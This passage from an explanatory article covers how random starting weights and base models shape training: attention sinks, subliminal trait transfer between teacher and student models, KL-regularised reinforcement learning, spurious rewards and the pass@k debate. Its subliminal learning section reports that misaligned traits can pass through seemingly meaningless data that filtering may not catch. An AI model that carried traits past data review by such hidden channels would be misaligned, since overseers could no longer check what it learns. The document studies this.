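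### When a trace matters for behaviour

A trace is detectable if enough measurements can separate it from chance, but it matters for behaviour only if it changes what a model does in a situation that someone cares about. The SeedPrint correlation is tiny and shows up on random inputs that no user would write. Suzuki and colleagues found differences in ordinary text, but these are mostly in word frequencies, and the researchers think they are unlikely to cause significant practical problems.

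None of these experiments tested whether the models differed more on inputs unlike their training data, as the copies of BERT did despite almost identical scores on ordinary test data. A suitable test would be to train models from several random starts on the same data in the same order, then compare them on questions where a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers.

Properties shared by all random starts may also matter. Trained transformers often give the first token of a text far more attention than its content warrants, which is called an attention sink. In an untrained model, attention at position $i$ averages about $i$ signals, so its output has only $1/i$ of the variance it has at the first position, and the first token stands out. When Li and colleagues rescaled the outputs to even out the variance, attention sinks practically disappeared from the trained model. Its perplexity,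 a measure of prediction error, changed only from 21.3 to 21.0 on one set of texts and from 30.4 to 30.5 on another. Because the rescaling stayed in place throughout training, the experiment doesn't show that the initial imbalance was enough to cause the sinks.

### Subliminal learning

Starting weights can have a much larger effect when one model learns from another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way. Removing suspicious examples may not prevent this because, according to the paper, the signal does not lie in the meaning of the text.

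Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher take one small training step $\Delta$. On any input $x$, its output changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J = \nabla_w f(\theta_0,x)$ measures how strongly the output responds to each weight. A student that takes one gradient step towards the teacher's output on $x$, with squared error as its loss, moves by about $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between the two steps is

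$$\Delta^\top\bigl(J^\top J\,\Delta\bigr) = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore points partly in the same direction as the teacher's or, at worst, at right angles to it. This holds for every $x$, including inputs unrelated to what the teacher learned.

For example, let both models predict $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and start with weights $(1,1)$. The teacher trains on the input $(1,0)$ and its weights move to $(1.2,\ 1)$. The student trains only on the input $(1,1)$, for which the teacher's output is now 2.2, and matches it by moving its weights to $(1.1,\ 1.1)$. On $(1,0)$, which the student did not train on, it now predicts 1.1 instead of 1, half of the teacher's change.

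If the student and teacher start from different weights, the student's first error on $x$ mostly reflects that difference, not what the teacher learned. In a neural network, the student's $J$ also differs from the teacher's, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even when they share starting weights, the argument covers only one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs, whereas a student language model takes many steps and is trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled.

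In an experiment on the role of random starting weights, a small teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student network was trained only on images of random noise, to match extra outputs of the teacher that did not stand for any digit. The student then recognised more than 50% of real digits (guessing would give 10%), but only if it had started with the same random weights as the teacher.

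The language models started from the same pre-trained model. Two base models usually differ in architecture and training data as well as in their random starting weights, so the failures to transfer traits between them don't show which difference was responsible. When *Nature* published the study in 2026, Nature Asia reported that the researchers still considered the mechanism unclear and thought the traits they had tested, such as favourite animals and trees, were simple.

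Later work found that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students that learned through LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

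Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share was 9.1% at rank 4, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, but the preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. The effect disappeared when training could change all the student's weights.

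The effect depended on the prompt as much as on the rank. During training, every example began with a standard instruction that introduced the model as Qwen. When the test left out this instruction, the share of wolf answers at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. When Nief and colleagues switched off the LoRA correction only at the tokens of the name "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared for the animals they tested this way.

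They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. The evidence is good for the open models they studied, but the conclusion is too broad. The digit experiment trained an ordinary small network without LoRA, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation holds for the GPT models in the original study. The new results do show that having the same starting weights is not enough, because these students shared a base model with their teachers and often picked up little or nothing.

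## Pre-trained models as starting policies

Reinforcement learning that starts from a pre-trained language model is a very large-scale warm start. Pre-training on text gives many good answers some probability, so the model can often earn a reward within a few attempts. A network with random weights would almost never do so. The model learns from the answers it samples, so the pre-trained weights strongly affect what it can learn.

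Each token is an action here, and a complete answer is an episode. The reward can come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Most experiments in this section use a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, it reinforces none. The base model is the model before this training begins.

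### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to some question, and $r(y)$ the reward for that answer. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The solution has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

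where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_0(y) = \log \pi^*(y) + \log Z - r(y)/\beta$. When we put this into $J$, the rewards cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation for agents that take many steps.

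*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or checked answers.

Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the base model is correct with probability $p$. The best policy is then correct with probability

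$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 148, so training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 148.

| Correct at the start | Correct at the optimum, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 13% | 96% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

With $\beta = 0.2$, two models that get the same reward for the same answers can end at 94% and 13% because they started at 10% and 0.1%, respectively. More training would not close this gap, since both models are already at their optimum.

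The formula also preserves the proportions among answers with equal rewards. If a model starts with 9% probability on one correct solution and 1% on another, it ends with about 85% and 9%.

Replacing the reference policy during training can weaken the base model's influence. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), a method for prolonged training called ProRL does this periodically. If each round reached its optimum at $\beta = 0.2$, a correct answer that started with a probability of 0.1% would rise to 13% in the first round and 96% in the second. Equally good answers would still have the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base model.

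### Without the penalty

Some training recipes leave out the KL penalty. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the formula gives all the probability to correct answers, still in their starting proportions. But an algorithm without a penalty need not preserve these proportions.

In the softmax update from the three-action example, an action's number changes in proportion to how often the policy takes it. If a wrong answer starts at 90% and two correct solutions start at 9% and 1%, then by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the common solution has 98.6% and the rare one has 0.4%. The rare solution briefly rises to about 2% and then declines, even though it earns the same reward as the common one.

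A language model gets no reinforcement for an answer it never samples, like an agent that never finds a reward. With eight samples per question and 20 passes through the questions, a correct answer with a 0.1% probability per sample has an 85% chance of never appearing. The answer can still become more likely indirectly, because training on other questions changes the same weights, and lowering the probability of wrong answers makes the remaining answers more likely.

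### Changing the starting probability directly

The most direct test of this is to keep the reward fixed and change only how likely the base model is to earn it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded four models for producing a particular film quotation. They trained each model twice, once from its original weights and once after fine-tuning that made the quotation more likely.

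| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

The largest unmodified model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. In a third version, Clay and colleagues fine-tuned the models to avoid the quotation, and all four stayed at zero.

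A more informative reward can make up for a poor start. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% when the reward rose with the similarity between its output and the quotation. On a competition mathematics problem, a Qwen model that began at about 4% reached only 10% when the reward depended on the final answer, but 92% when it also got credit for five intermediate steps. This is good evidence that a low starting probability isn't an absolute limit, but it comes from a single problem, and whoever writes such a reward must already know the solution's steps. A version of the model that had learned to avoid the correct answer earned more and more partial credit but never solved the problem.

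### Same training, different base models

Ordinary base models also differ in ways nobody designed. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times4$. Both models started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

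Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that these habits, along with setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target, explained the models' different results from training. They tested this by priming the models, which means briefly fine-tuning them on example solutions before reinforcement learning.

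- After priming with examples that showed the habits, Llama learned as well as Qwen.
- Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well.
- Examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%.

The second result shows that Llama did not simply learn the solutions, and the third shows that longer answers alone weren't enough. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, but not after the same amount of text with few of them. Together these results are strong evidence that the habits caused the improvement, though they cover only one game and two small models.

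A base model's score can be a poor guide to how much it will improve with reinforcement learning. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. Two of the checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. A checkpoint from early in pre-training, after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 percentage points on average. One from the end of the main pre-training stage, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points.

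### Rewards that carry no information

The influence of the base model is easiest to see when the reward gives no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy before this training was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
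|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |

The uninformative rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to its habit of writing Python code in its answers, which it had no way to run. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 59.5%, about half of the observed gain. Making the base model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.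 The same sentence cut a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

It is less clear why rewarding answers by coin toss should strengthen this habit. Every answer then gets the same average reward, so under a KL penalty the best policy is the base model. The improvement must come from how the algorithm handles random fluctuations.

In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, a rule in GRPO and PPO that stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far in one round of updates. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping only blocks decreases. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping,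 the steady improvement disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance depending on the seed.

According to Mao and colleagues, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping bias does not explain the gains, and that stronger models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Another proposed explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended.

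Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues saw gains from coin-toss rewards on newly generated problems. They also separated the effect of the weights from that of the data by recording answers from two OLMo-2 checkpoints and training both checkpoints on both sets of answers. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pre-training stage and the other from 5 billion tokens later, after a switch to more carefully selected text. All four combinations used identical coin-toss rewards, with 16 runs each.

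| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Better answers helped both checkpoints, but the later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. The starting weights therefore determine both which answers the model samples and how much it improves from a given set. Comparisons between agents and language models could not separate these effects.

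The questions used in training also matter. Clay and colleagues trained models with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, using either 100 mathematics questions or 10,000 questions of many kinds. The narrow set improved Qwen's mathematics, while the broad set helped little or did harm. For a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model, the narrow set cut accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32% but barely affected general knowledge, while the broad set worsened performance on everything they measured. They suggest that a narrow set makes a model more certain of whatever it already tends to do, which helps only if that is usually right.

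### How much seeds vary from one base model

The same base model can also lead to very different results. In another experiment with coin-toss rewards, Mao and colleagues trained the later checkpoint on its own fresh answers with eight seeds. Four runs reached accuracies between 59% and 77.5%. The average gain across all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting 13.5%. If half of all runs succeed, a team that trains three has a one in four chance of seeing them all succeed or all fail.

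Rewards for correct answers gave more consistent gains, but four runs from the earlier checkpoint still had final scores ranging from 61.5% to 90.5%. The base model made a large improvement possible in all four runs but did not determine how large it was.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

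$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is practically 100%. After training, it solves one question 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 has risen to 45% and pass@256 has fallen to 50%, so the model is much more likely to succeed on a single attempt but can solve only one of the two questions.

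*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics questions it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

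A base model could solve almost all the competition problems that it solved after reinforcement learning. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the base model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem ($k$).

In one test, a KL penalty of strength 0.001 did not preserve the base model's variety. It left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. The formula for the optimum preserves the proportions among correct answers, which would suggest the opposite result, but this was only one comparison at one strength.

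*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that more questions lost a verified solution during training than gained one. In some models, token choices became less certain even as the final answers became more uniform, so more varied wording does not necessarily mean more varied solutions.

In a reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the decline in pass@k but explain it differently. They point out that a model that solves a question once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 1. More training on that question can't raise this figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions and so harm performance on other questions. In their experiment, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, while pass@256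 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues trained a model only on questions it had failed in all eight attempts, so the only feedback was that its answers were wrong. Its pass@256 still rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. In ordinary training, the model also learned to solve some questions that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number. Some of these changes may be luck, because a model that solves a question 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

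Results from longer training also suggest that a short run can make the limits of the base model look firmer than they are. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* analyses a small model in which training first strengthens a common but mediocre answer and only later moves to a better one that was rare at the start, much as in the softmax plateau. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models on programming tasks, where success rises suddenly after a long stretch of almost no reward. One model collapsed when training continued past that point.

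Other experiments identify conditions under which reinforcement learning adds abilities. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled everything its models learned before reinforcement learning, which then raised pass@128 by up to 42% on tasks slightly harder than those in pre-training. There was no gain when pre-training had already covered the tasks or when the tasks were far too hard. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills if they had first learned each skill separately. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but it used guidance from a teacher on the hardest questions, so reinforcement learning alone may not explain the improvement.

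Both sides can be partly right. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time. This is sharpening, because the base model could already do every step, but it produces an ability that no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have found.

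### Changes inside the model

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) compares the internal signals of models before and after training. It finds that training changed the final answer probabilities but did not reshape the internal signals related to arithmetic errors. This supports the view that training mainly sharpens existing abilities.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found more mixed results. Many internal features linked to reasoning existed in the base model and only grew stronger, but 13 had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. The paper concludes that training built these 13 from scratch, but they may have been present in the base model before they played a measurable part in reasoning. The two studies looked at different signals, so both results could be correct.

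### Which habits persist

The KL formula predicts which of a base model's tendencies should survive training. Suppose 3% of the base model's correct solutions contain a rude remark, and the reward depends only on the final answer. At the optimum, 3% of correct solutions will still contain one, however accurate the model becomes. If rude solutions are wrong more often than polite ones, rudeness will become rarer overall, even though the reward doesn't depend on it directly.

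Experiments without a strong penalty show the same dependence on the reward. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was more accurate when it used code, did so more often under uninformative rewards. Rewards for correct answers also increased its use of code at first, but this declined as the model got better at solving problems in words. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B initially used code in 92% of its answers, although it was right more often without code (61.5%) than with it (39.9%). Rewards for correct answers made it use less code. Averaged over the rewards that changed this habit, the switch to plain language accounted for about 94% of the model's improvement.

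Whether a habit survives can also depend on which other habits the model has. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened working backwards and setting intermediate goals. When they primed it with only backtracking and one of the weakened habits, that habit persisted.

A stronger base model can reach the same accuracy while changing its answers less, so it can keep more of its other behaviour. If the base model is correct with probability $p$, the nearest policy that is always correct keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the base model is $-\ln p$, which is 2.3 when $p$ is 10% and 6.9 when $p$ is 0.1%.

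These experiments measured reasoning habits and accuracy, not values such as honesty. The formula applies to values too, since it depends only on starting probabilities and rewards. But a reward for correct answers could favour or discourage a value in ways that are hard to foresee, as it did with Qwen's use of code. Researchers could test this by giving several base models different values, training them all with the same reward, and measuring how much of the difference remains.
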